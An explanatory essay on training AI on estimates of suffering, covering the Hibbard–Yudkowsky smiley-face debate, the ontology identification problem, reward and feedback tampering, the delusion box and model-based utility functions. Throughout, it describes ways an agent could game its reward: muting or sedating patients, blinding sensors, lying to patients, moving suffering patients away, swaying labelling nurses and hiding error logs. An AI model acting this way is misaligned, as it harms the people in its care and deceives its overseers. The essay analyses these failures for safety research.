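# Fooling a welfare estimator: rewards on inferred suffering and the ontology identification problem

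## Rewarding an AI for what it infers about suffering

A welfare estimator is a system that estimates how well or badly a person or animal is faring from signs such as facial expression, voice, words, body signals and medical history. One proposal in AI safety would train an AI on such an estimate, giving it a higher score the less suffering the estimator infers. The proposal responds to a weakness in a simpler scheme, which rewards an AI whenever visible distress goes away. Under that scheme, an AI can earn as much by hiding distress as by relieving it. Scoring the suffering behind the signs is meant to fix this. Since the early 2000s, people have debated whether it does, or whether the AI could still earn points without relieving suffering by misleading the estimator.

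### Reward, policy and the hidden state of a patient

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, but nobody tells it which action was right. Over many trials it shifts toward actions that bring more reward. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what the program has observed. Designers steer this process mainly through the reward function, which calculates the reward. Their reasons for choosing that function don't affect training, which can reinforce any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour that would appal them.

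Suffering is what statisticians call a latent variable, a quantity that can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from things that can. For example, a nurse might infer that a patient is in pain from a clenched jaw and a fast pulse. An estimator is any procedure, carried out by a person or by software, that turns such observations into a figure for the hidden quantity. It has to rely on correlates of suffering, such as crying and tissue damage. These are useful because they usually accompany suffering, but actors can cry on cue and some people in agony go silent.

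Suppose a care robot looks after a patient recovering at home from surgery. It has a camera for the patient's face, a microphone for the voice and a wristband for the heart rate. It can shift the pillows, fetch water, talk, call a nurse and hand over drugs. It receives a reward every minute, and the designers want that reward to be high when the patient's suffering is low. A computer cannot evaluate "suffering is low" directly, so the designers have to substitute something it can evaluate.

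### Three targets for the reward

The simplest replacement is to score the signs themselves. The designers could subtract a point for every grimace, every moan and every minute with a pulse above 90. This score is easy to calculate and check. An AI can do well on it by giving painkillers on time, but also by giving a drug that relaxes the facial muscles or by scolding the patient for moaning until the moaning stops.

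A second possibility is to reward the robot on an estimate of suffering given the signs. Write *S* for the patient's suffering and *x* for everything the robot has on record, its own past actions included. The reward is then −E[*S* | *x*], minus the suffering that one should expect in the light of that record. A small calculation shows what this buys. Suppose that 30% of patients in this condition are in severe pain at any given minute, that a patient in severe pain is still and silent in 20% of minutes, and that a comfortable patient is still and silent in 90% of them. After one quiet minute, the probability of severe pain is

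(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09.

The quiet minute has lowered the estimate from 30% to 9%. Now suppose the robot has just given a muscle relaxant under which 95% of patients lie still and silent, whether they hurt or not. The same quiet minute is then no evidence about pain, so the estimate stays at 30%. Giving the drug benefits a robot rewarded on the outward signs but not one rewarded on the estimate. This advantage of rewarding the estimate depends on the estimator having a record of the drug and an accurate account of its effects.

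The third target is −*S*, suffering itself. No one can connect a reward to it directly, because a computer receives only signs that need interpretation, whether a grimace, a brain scan or the patient's own word. This target serves as the standard for judging the other two.

The first two targets are less distinct than they seem. An estimate of suffering is also a function of the signs, but it uses more history and more knowledge of causes. The earliest dispute about rewards of this kind was over how much these additions help.

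### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws are always ambiguous, and he worried that a super-intelligent machine would search them for loopholes as a lawyer might. Learning needs values to reinforce behaviour, so he proposed choosing those values well. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines as their basic emotions, with positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are not. Predictions of future happiness and measures such as health and wealth could also serve as rewards. Hibbard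 warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

The column does not make clear whether the target is the faces and voices, which are signs of happiness, or the machine's estimate of happiness based on them. The argument that followed was largely about which of these the machine would end up pursuing.

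Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, raised the first objection on a mailing list in May 2003. He wrote that a reward for happy expressions could be satisfied by a euphoria drug or by quintillions of tiny manufactured mannequins, and that the design would seem to work until the machine was able to make them. Hibbard (2003) replied on the same list that this described a stimulus-response loop and had nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world, in which happiness goes with a loving family, shelter, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He gave the example that he is moved by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, yet his model of the world never leads him to think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. But Hibbard rejects the tape recording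 because he cares about his wife as well as the sound, and the question in dispute is whether a machine reinforced by the sound would come to care about her too.

The better-known version of the objection is in Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* that had circulated in draft two years earlier. It quotes the 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure, meaning code that does something other than its programmers think. Yudkowsky first tells a story that he admits may be apocryphal. The US Army wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then correctly classified all 100 photographs they had held back. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank pictures had all been taken on cloudy days and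 the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. More than one rule can fit the same examples, and nobody finds out which one a machine has learned until the circumstances change. Yudkowsky asked whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" if a superintelligence got its values from a smile-recogniser trained in this way.

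Hibbard thought this absurd. In *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to the same mailing list, Hibbard (2006) answered that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will be able to build recognition of human expressions that is better than any human's and "will certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page for the chapter's readers, Hibbard (2006) objected more sharply that the scenario needs a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

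He was right on the narrow point, and ordinary image-recognition software now easily separates cartoons from photographs of people. But Yudkowsky's point was slightly different. Replying a day later, Yudkowsky (2006) said that a result such as the tank-spotter's is "foolish" only by comparison with what the programmers had in mind. Given the same photographs, a network the size of a galaxy could just as easily learn to recognize the weather instead of the tanks. While the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody can mark one as a wrong answer.

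He then made the most useful point in the exchange, that telling two things apart is different from sorting them as a human would wish. Hibbard's message of 15 June 2006 reproduces the argument at length. In the example, a machine is given pictures of smiles marked "plus" and pictures of dogs, boats and cars marked "minus". One rule that fits these examples perfectly groups molecular smileys with the smiles, and another that fits equally well groups them with the boats. Any competent machine can tell a smiley from a smile, but the pictures don't determine which label the smiley should get.

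Hibbard accepted the rewording and answered that people agree very widely on what counts as a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as people do if their agreement reinforces its classifications. By then he had also given up the hard-wiring. A 2004 paper of his had proposed two layers of learning. The first learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is reinforced by human agreement. The second learns how to act, and is reinforced by the happiness that the first recognises. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, since the smileys would just be replaced by tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" His objection is fair, because agreement, like a smile, reaches the machine as a sign. The new layer does help while people can correct the machine's mistakes, which Yudkowsky's galactic example deliberately rules out.

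Another participant, Robin Lee Powell, asked what would stop the machine from finding people's pleasure centres and leaving them switched on. Hibbard replied on 8 June 2006 that people do not recognise that condition as long-term life satisfaction, so a machine that recognised satisfaction the way people do would not either. Powell objected that a person refrains because they care what others say they want, whereas this machine would care only about what makes others happy. *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008) restates Hibbard's position. It proposes that the machine should value people's expressions of long-term life satisfaction over short-term euphoria, and should keep relearning from the general human consensus what those expressions are. Unhappiness should weigh more than happiness, and a dead person should count as maximally unhappy, so that the machine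 always has a reason to prevent a death.

Four years later, Hibbard withdrew the idea for a reason of his own. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that a machine rewarded in this way would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He called this the true error and the smiley-face argument moot. The same problem affects a reward based on actual suffering. If the care robot could dull a patient's capacity for distress, suffering really would fall and an accurate estimator would record the drop, so the reward would favour dulling it. Hibbard later turned to utility functions that an agent computes from its own model of the world. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) defends them as the natural way to keep an agent from deluding itself.

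### Can the estimate be fooled, and is it an estimate of suffering?

If we set aside human modification, two questions remain about the robot's reward, which were conflated in the mailing-list argument. The first is whether something can make the estimate wrong, and the second is whether the quantity being estimated is really suffering.

Let *Z* be whatever quantity the estimator has in fact learned to estimate, and *Ẑ* its current estimate of it. If all three quantities share a scale, the gap between the patient's suffering and the figure that sets the reward splits into two parts:

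*S* − *Ẑ* = (*S* − *Z*) + (*Z* − *Ẑ*).

The first bracket is the distance between suffering and the estimated quantity, and the second is the error in estimating that quantity.

Suppose first that the designers have done well and *Z* is suffering. The robot moves its microphone into the hall and turns the wristband so that it misses every third heartbeat. The patient's suffering is 8 on a scale of 10, but the estimator, working from silence and a slow pulse, estimates it at 2. The first bracket is 0 and the second is 6. With accurate inputs, the same estimator would have been right.

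Suppose now that nobody tampers with the sensors, but the estimator learned to track tissue damage because it was trained on surgical patients, among whom the worst injuries mostly went with the worst pain. This patient's wound has healed well, and the estimator correctly puts tissue damage at 1. But the patient lies awake terrified that the tumour will come back, and their suffering is 8 out of 10. The second bracket is 0 because the estimator is right about tissue damage. The first is 7 because the patient's suffering is that much higher than the tissue damage the estimator tracks.

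The two failures need very different repairs. Sealed sensors and a second microphone would have caught the first robot, but they would not have helped the second patient, because they would only have improved the data on tissue damage. The second patient needs an estimator tied to a different quantity, and finding that quantity inside a model that a machine has learned for itself is a case of the ontology identification problem. Testing on more surgical patients might never reveal the need for a different estimator, because the two quantities rise and fall together in those patients, much as tanks and clouds appeared together in the Army's photographs.

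The same split explains why Hibbard and Yudkowsky talked past each other for so long. Hibbard took the smiley-face scenario as a claim about the second bracket, that a superintelligence would mistake a molecule for a happy person, and he reasonably found that hard to believe. Yudkowsky was making a claim about the first bracket, that the machine would learn a category that includes such molecules and then correctly classify them as members.

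## How an estimate of suffering can fall while suffering does not

Suppose the designers of the care robot have correctly chosen suffering as the quantity to estimate, and have found the estimator accurate on thousands of hospital patients. Nobody on those wards stood to gain from changing how the patients looked or sounded, so the estimator learned how crying relates to suffering when nobody is trying to change the crying. A robot rewarded on the estimate can gain by changing it, and the relationship in the hospital data may then no longer hold.

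*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a similar problem for banks. Customers may change their finances to suit a model that predicts credit risk, until the model no longer works. The robot's case is worse because the robot acts on a patient, while the customers change only their own finances.

### Muting and helping

Take the probabilities from the quiet patient again, this time with crying as the only sign. Three patients in ten are suffering. In any given minute a suffering patient cries with probability 0.8 and a comfortable one with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a crying patient is suffering is

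(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.774,

and the chance that a silent patient is suffering is 0.087, which the earlier example rounded to 9%. While the robot does nothing, patients cry in 31% of minutes, and the average estimate is 0.31 × 0.774 + 0.69 × 0.087 = 0.30. That is exactly right, and it is the accuracy that the designers found in their tests.

Now give the robot two actions. Muting stops the crying and leaves the suffering as it was. Every minute is then silent, and the estimate is 0.087 every time. Helping halves the chance of suffering to 0.15. Helped patients cry in 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 20.5% of minutes. The estimator has no information about the help, so it still assigns 0.774 to crying and 0.087 to silence, and its average comes to

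0.205 × 0.774 + 0.795 × 0.087 ≈ 0.228.

The robot's reward rises as the estimate falls, so muting wins by about 0.14.

More effective help would not change the result. Even if a cure ended all suffering, comfortable patients would still cry one minute in ten, and the estimate would average 0.156. No action can produce a lower estimate than muting, because muting guarantees silence, and silence gives the lowest estimate. Raising the estimate for silence wouldn't help either, as long as the estimate for crying stayed higher.

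The example assumes that both actions take the robot the same effort. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) show why this matters in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, which studies people who adapt to a classifier, such as job applicants who know that a company's software counts their contributions to open-source projects. An applicant who changes the prediction without becoming a better engineer is gaming the classifier, and one who becomes a better engineer is improving. A classifier that relies entirely on an effect of skill can still encourage improvement if faking the effect takes more effort than acquiring the skill. The robot would likewise help if muting took over 0.14 more effort than helping. But the designers would have to know how much effort each action takes and what it causes. Miller and colleagues proved that designing incentives for improvement is as hard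 as discovering the causal structure.

Another approach is to estimate suffering from its causes. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) finds that classifiers built on causal features have bounded error when the data shift, while those that exploit spurious correlations risk being gamed. The robot's estimator could use the state of the wound and the time since the last painkiller, which muting does not affect. But it would then miss suffering that has other causes, such as that of a patient who lies awake afraid of the tumour.

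### Telling the estimator what the robot did

As with the muscle relaxant, a record of the robot's actions corrects the estimate. Silence after muting is not evidence about suffering, so the estimate stays at 0.30. After the robot helps, the estimator starts from 0.15. Crying raises this to 0.585 and silence lowers it to 0.038. The average over many minutes is 0.15, so helping now earns more reward than muting.

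| Robot's action | True chance of suffering | Average estimate from crying alone | Average estimate from crying and the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Muting | 0.30 | 0.087 | 0.30 |
| Helping | 0.15 | 0.228 | 0.15 |
| Complete cure | 0 | 0.156 | 0 |

The last column matches the true chances because an estimator that knows how the agent acts and what the actions do will be correct on average, however little it sees. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a version of this for human evaluators, whose preferences between samples of an AI's behaviour are used to train it. An evaluator who knew the AI's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would give correct feedback on average without observing anything. They call these assumptions unrealistic, and the rest of their paper is about evaluators who know less.

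In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. An evaluator who finds no message about a program has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it. If the evaluator assigns a low enough probability to hiding, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. In simulations, the assistant switched to hiding errors at exactly the probability the theory predicted. Suspicion works here, unlike with the crying patients, because a successful installation leaves its own message, so an empty log is not the best possible sign. An estimator for the care robot could likewise look for positive signs, such as the patient eating and chatting. A muscle relaxant would remove these signs along with the crying.

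Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when an agent sacrifices real value to make its good work visible, as a robot would if it woke sleeping patients so that they could say they were comfortable. In deceptive inflation, the agent scores better by making the evaluator overrate it more. If the state of the world fully determines what the evaluator observes, any policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't must involve at least one of the two.

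Designers who know how an evaluator will misread the evidence can correct for it. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four simulated cases. In three, it produced the best policy where ordinary training had not. In the fourth, the feedback was compatible with more than one set of values, and the assistant kept hiding errors. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) explores ways to make such corrections without an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs.

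A record of the robot's action can make the estimate worse if the estimator is wrong about what the action does. Suppose the record shows that the robot gave a drug, which the estimator treats as a painkiller that halves suffering, but the drug only stops the crying. When the crying stops, the estimator puts suffering at 0.038. Without the record it would have said 0.087, so the extra information has increased the error. Inference therefore protects only against actions that the estimator models correctly, and the outcome depends on whether the robot or the estimator has the better model of what the robot can do. The robot has an advantage because it can learn by trial and error that a drug increases its reward without knowing why, while the estimator needs to know the drug's effect in advance. One proposed answer is to compute the reward from the robot's own model of the world.

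### Altering the sensor

The simplest way to lower the estimate is to interfere with the equipment. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines input tampering broadly enough to include this. A reward function relies on some relationship between its inputs and the features of the world that matter for the task. Designers expect this relationship to vary a little, for instance when a robot turns its head. An agent tampers with the input if it changes the relationship beyond the intended range.

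The definition refers to the features that matter because a purely physical description of the camera would miss obvious cases. If the robot holds a photograph of a contented patient in front of the lens, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but the picture no longer depends on the patient's condition. This deceives the estimator, as does moving the microphone into the hall. Neither makes the patient feel better, and both may delay help.

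Everitt and colleagues add that the robot's incentive to tamper depends on whether it shares a sensor with the estimator. If both use the same camera, the photograph also blocks the robot's view, and the robot will have trouble fetching water. If the reward function has its own observations, the robot can corrupt them without blocking its own view, so the net incentive is stronger. A separate camera for the estimator is therefore a good precaution only if the robot can't reach it.

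Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tested this kind of deception in a small simulated world. People ask a carer for water and come to harm if it does not serve them within two steps. The carer also earns reward from a task of its own. Balogh added an action called "hide", which earns as much reward as a fast version of that task, does nothing for the thirsty person and falsifies the report of the outcome. A carer that learned from the reports chose "hide" on almost every step. It caused harm at a rate of 0.264 per step, 22 times the unavoidable level of 0.012, while the reported rate was 0.000. A second carer learned from changes in the person's actual state, and its harm stayed at the unavoidable level.

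The second carer succeeded because Balogh had given it a rule under which a request that disappears without relief counts as harm, whether or not anyone records it. Balogh acknowledges that the rule would fail if a carer could fake the relief.

### Suppressing the person's expression

The robot can also change what reaches the sensor without touching the sensor itself, for example by giving the patient a muscle relaxant or scolding them for moaning. This too is input tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition, because the patient's face and voice no longer vary with suffering as the designers assumed.

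People can suppress their expressions without feeling better. *Psychological Resilience* cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which suppression had a large effect on expression but no consistent effect on negative feeling. Suppression may also reduce positive feeling and disrupt relationships, so a scolded patient could be worse off while the estimate of their suffering falls. According to *Regulation of positive and negative emotion*, suppressing negative emotion increases cardiovascular activation, which the robot's wristband might detect. This would help the estimator only if it had learned that a calm face with a racing pulse can mean suppressed distress.

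Paralysing drugs can make even measures of brain activity misleading about whether someone is aware. In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026) analysed the electrical brain activity of six healthy volunteers in three conditions: awake, awake but paralysed by a muscle relaxant, and paralysed under deep sedation. They trained classifiers on the usual comparison, ordinary wakefulness against sedation, and many measures separated the two almost perfectly. They then tested the classifiers on recordings made while the volunteers were awake but paralysed. Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure of how varied the signal is, identified 0% of these recordings as aware, while alpha power, the strength of one band of brain waves, identified 93%.

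Many of the measures had apparently been responding to electrical activity from muscles, which the relaxant removes. The estimates are rough because there were only six volunteers, and the measures were meant to track awareness, not suffering. Still, this is a real case of the failure in the crying example. The usual comparison could not reveal it because muscle activity and awareness disappeared together. Halder and colleagues found it only because they tested people who were aware but had no muscle activity. An estimator of suffering would need a similar test on patients whose signs of suffering someone has deliberately suppressed.

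### Changing how people see their own condition

False reassurance is harder to classify. Suppose the robot tells the frightened patient that the tumour will certainly not come back, when nobody knows that. If the patient believes it, they become less afraid and really do suffer less, at least for a while, so the estimator correctly records an improvement even though the robot has deceived the patient. A reward for low suffering therefore encourages the lie, unless it also counts the patient's interest in knowing the truth or the harm of learning it later.

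The robot could instead persuade the patient that the pain they rate 8 is what everyone else calls a 3. The patient then sincerely reports 3 but still hurts as much as before. This misleads both the patient and the estimator, and a lie detector wouldn't catch it because the patient isn't lying.

Sedation may relieve suffering or only conceal it. In palliative sedation, doctors lower a dying patient's consciousness to relieve suffering they can't treat in any other way. Six, Laureys and colleagues (2018), in *Comfort in palliative sedation (Compas)*, ask whether these patients are completely free of pain. The patients can no longer say, so carers have to judge by observation. *Do palliative care patients and relatives think it would be acceptable* warns that observation may be unreliable, since an unresponsive person may still be aware.

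Anaesthetists can check whether a motionless patient is still responsive by using the isolated forearm technique, which keeps the muscle relaxant out of one arm so that the patient can move it on request. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* reports a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 apparently anaesthetised patients responded at some point. Stillness under sedation is therefore weak evidence that a patient is experiencing nothing. A response does not show that the patient was in pain, however, and most patients who respond remember nothing.

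Even sedation that works perfectly is a problem, because the robot would gain reward by sedating every patient with a mild headache. This problem led Hibbard to withdraw his proposal. Better inference cannot solve it, because the estimate is already correct.

### Choosing whom to observe

The robot can also improve its score by changing who is in the data. Imagine a ward of ten patients, three of whom are suffering. If the robot arranges for two of those three to move to another ward, one of the remaining eight is suffering, and the average falls from 0.30 to 0.125. The robot scores better this way than it did by really helping patients under the fully informed estimator. The estimate is right about each patient who remains, and nobody has faked a sign. The error is that the average includes only the patients under observation, while the designers cared about everyone. The score is the same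 whether the move leaves the two patients better or worse off.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe the same incentive in news recommendation. A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning to predict them better or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. They distinguish a change in who the users are from a change in how a given user responds to content. Moving patients is a change of the first kind, and muting them is closer to the second.

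In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, learners often did not exploit the incentive under ordinary training, but they did when an outer loop ran several of them in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst with copies of the best. In simulated news recommendation, systems trained with the outer loop changed their user base more than ordinarily trained systems that performed equally well, although the reward was the same. A care robot that has never moved a patient to improve its score might therefore start doing so after a routine change to its training method. The researchers tried to remove the effect by rotating learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in simple tests but not in the recommendation simulation.

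A more direct remedy on the ward is to fix the list of patients in advance and keep scoring those who leave. Hibbard's rule does this for people who die, counting them as maximally unhappy.

### Influencing the labels used for retraining

Designers will probably retrain the estimator periodically on new recordings, which nurses label by judging how much each patient is suffering. The robot could then change the estimator itself by influencing those labels. It might call the nurse who rates suffering lowest whenever a label is due, or settle the patient just before the nurse arrives. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering and group it with reward function tampering, because it changes how the system will score future inputs.

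*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes what a safe learning process would look like. In its example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises, and finds banking more rewarding. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the advice by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable when the agent's actions can shift its expected result in this way. In an uninfluenceable process, the result depends only on facts the agent cannot change, and asking a parent merely reveals them.

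Preventing a shift in the expected result is not enough. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards. The chance that the agent will be rewarded for a white win is still one half, but it now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

Collecting labels only on wards where the robot does not work keeps it from influencing them, so lenient nurses and well-timed visits no longer matter. However, these wards supply the same passive data that caused the original problem. The data include no muted patients from whom the estimator could learn what muting looks like.

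Suppose instead that the labels come from the robot's own ward and are honest, because nurses ask every patient once the muting drug has worn off. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of repeated retraining and gives conditions under which it settles at a stable point, where the model fits the data that its own use produces. If the robot mutes everyone, the retrained estimator correctly gives silent patients a 30% chance of suffering. Nobody cries any more, so the new data contain nothing to update the old figure of 0.774 for crying. Estimated suffering is now 0.30 if the robot mutes and 0.205 × 0.774 + 0.795 × 0.30 ≈ 0.40 if it helps, so it goes on muting. The paper's guarantee concerns prediction error, which is low on this ward. To get the robot to help, the designers would have to make it help some patients without muting them, and include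 a record of its actions in the next round of training.

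## Rewards computed from the agent's own model of the world

Designers could remove the care robot's advantage over a separate estimator by computing the reward from the robot's own world model, the part that represents its surroundings and predicts what will happen. If that model predicts that a drug will stop the crying but not the pain, the reward calculation uses the same prediction. This is the strongest version of the proposal to reward inferred suffering. It grew out of a thought experiment about agents that can rewrite their own inputs.

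### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a device called a delusion box. It sits between an agent and the rest of the world, and it passes everything the agent observes through a small program that the agent submits along with each action. At the start the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that turns every picture into a picture of a contented patient. The box represents any means by which an agent can control its own inputs, such as taping a photograph over a lens.

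Their main case is an idealised reinforcement-learning agent, which receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. If the box exists, the agent can use it to set its reward to 1 at every step. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and *r̄* the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is then worth at least *p*. Leaving it alone is worth at most

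*p* × *r̄* + (1 − *p*) × 1,

where the last term generously assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r̄*). If honest work earns 0.6 on average, the threshold is about 0.71, and if it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. Better prospects from honest work make the agent wait for more certainty, but the threshold stays below 1 unless honest work is perfect. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as certain as it needs to be.

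They offer this as an argument, not a full proof. They argue that two other agents would also use the box: one with a goal defined by its observations, and one that tries to predict its observations and so feeds itself an easy sequence. An agent that seeks out what it can't predict would not use the box consistently, because it would learn little from its own program.

The reward-seeking agent can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, so it does not have to blind itself. A care robot built this way could accurately perceive its patient's distress and have no incentive to do anything about it.

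### Hibbard's two steps

Hibbard's reply, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), begins with his dogs, which are out of sight. He is confident that they are in the kitchen and, because he can't hear them, believes they are resting. He cares about their happiness and judges it from his mental model of the house, built from past observations. He can also watch a film without changing his beliefs about the real world. Someone who cares about the dogs themselves has a reason to avoid anything that would make this model inaccurate. Hibbard had made a similar point in 2003 with the tape recording of his wife's voice, but by 2012 he had a formula for it.

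The agent first chooses the model that best explains its experience:

λ(*h*) = argmax over *q* of *P*(*h* | *q*) × *ρ*(*q*).

*h* is the history, a record of everything the agent has done and observed. Each *q* is a candidate model, a program that takes in actions and produces observations, possibly with some randomness. *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that this program would have produced the recorded observations. *ρ*(*q*) is the probability of the program before any evidence. Hibbard sets it to 2 to the power of minus the program's length, so every extra bit halves it. "Argmax" means the agent picks the program with the largest product of these two probabilities.

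Suppose the record covers three minutes, in which the patient cries, falls silent and cries again. A program in which the patient cries with probability 0.8 each minute gives this record a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin gives it 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, it ranks higher, because the other program's fit is less than twice as good. If the patient goes on crying in about 80% of minutes, the better fit eventually outweighs the extra length.

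Call the winning model *q*₀. The agent then computes the utility of a history from the hidden states of that model:

*u*(*h*) = Σ over *z* of *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*₀) × *u*<sub>*q*₀</sub>(*h*, *z*).

Each *z* is a possible sequence of hidden states behind the observations. *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*₀) is the probability of that sequence given the record, and the final term is how good things are if that sequence occurred. The agent multiplies the two and adds up the results over all sequences. If utility is 1 when the patient is now comfortable and 0 when the patient is suffering, the sum is the probability that the patient is comfortable.

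This resembles the expected suffering −E[*S* | *x*] from the beginning of the debate, except that the probabilities come from the agent's own model and the agent applies them to futures it is considering. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), makes explicit that the agent scores an imagined future with the model it fitted to its real history. Otherwise a plan might score well by producing a record from which some other model would infer comfort.

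### What the planner expects from a covered camera

Research on planning under uncertainty already had a similar way of computing rewards. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, describe an agent that can't observe the state of the world directly. It keeps a belief state, which is a list of the probabilities it assigns to each possible state. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, it updates the probability of each state *s*′:

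*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *O*(*a*, *s*′, *o*) × Σ over *s* of *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × *b*(*s*).

*T* is the probability that the action turns state *s* into state *s*′, and *O* is the probability of the observation if the new state is *s*′. The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula separates the action's effect on the patient (*T*) from its effect on the signs (*O*).

Suppose the robot has only a camera. It has just seen the patient cry, so it puts the chance of suffering at 0.774, and it expects untreated suffering to last through the next minute. If it covers the lens, the picture will be black whether the patient is suffering or not. The new belief will be

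(0.774 × 1) / (0.774 × 1 + 0.226 × 1) = 0.774.

Placing a photograph of a contented patient in front of the lens would give the same result. Helping changes *T*, and if it halves the chance of suffering, the expected belief falls to 0.387. A planner compares these predictions before it acts, so it chooses to help.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish agents that optimise the state of the world from agents that optimise evidence about it. In their example, seeing milk in the fridge is evidence that there is milk, but deciding to look is not. Someone who looks while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes will see milk but learn nothing about whether there is any in the fridge.

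Covering the camera also deprives the planner of useful information. Suppose that 30% of patients are suffering, and that a painkiller ends the suffering but causes nausea, which counts as 0.2 on the same scale. A robot that can't see should give the drug to everyone, for an expected score of −0.2. A robot that can see should give it only to patients who cry. It then treats 31% of patients, each of whom lowers the score by 0.2 through nausea. The 69% it leaves untreated each have an 8.7% chance of suffering, so its expected score is about −0.12. Covering the lens therefore lowers the planner's expected score by about 0.08.

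Hibbard proved a result of this kind for a small artificial world. His agent earns utility by matching an action to a hidden variable, which it has to infer from two others it can observe. It can also set its own observations, as with a delusion box. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* puts the agent's accuracy at 0.99 if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it uses the box, so the agent doesn't use the box. The result depends on some randomness in the world, because in a fully predictable world an agent with an accurate model would have no further need to watch. Hibbard also acknowledges that he shows this only by examples, not for a broad class of agents.

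Cassandra and colleagues raise the worry that such an agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that things are going well. They answer that the agent can't purposely delude itself, because of the way it updates its beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) later explain that this requires the agent to have a correct model of what its actions do and what it will observe. Its beliefs then match the true probabilities, and the reward computed from them matches the true expected reward.

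Under that condition, the proposal does more than move the problem from the signs of distress to the inference. Designers do not need to list every way to hide distress, because the robot itself predicts that hiding distress achieves nothing. As the robot gets more capable, a separate estimator becomes easier to fool, whereas a planner's predictions should improve. But the planner would still sedate a patient with a mild headache.

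### A policy trained on the score

All of this concerns an agent that scores the futures it predicts. When a policy is trained, the score comes after the action instead. Suppose a software fault makes the estimator report no suffering for a minute whenever the camera restarts. A planner that scores its own predictions has no reason to cause a restart, because it predicts that the patient's condition will stay the same. A policy in training might restart the camera by knocking it accidentally, get a high score, and then knock it more often. The policy doesn't need to understand the fault for this to happen, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

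Engineers could add a world model to such a system without making it a planner. They could compute the score from the robot's beliefs and still train a policy on that score. The policy might learn to exploit faults in the calculation.

Even when the best plan under a reward completes the task, training may not find that plan. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small simulated maze. They earned rewards for reaching the goal and for relieving artificial "needs" that built up over time. Some agents had a button that reset these needs. With the button, agents learned to solve the maze in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second maze, the figures were 0 of 20 with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

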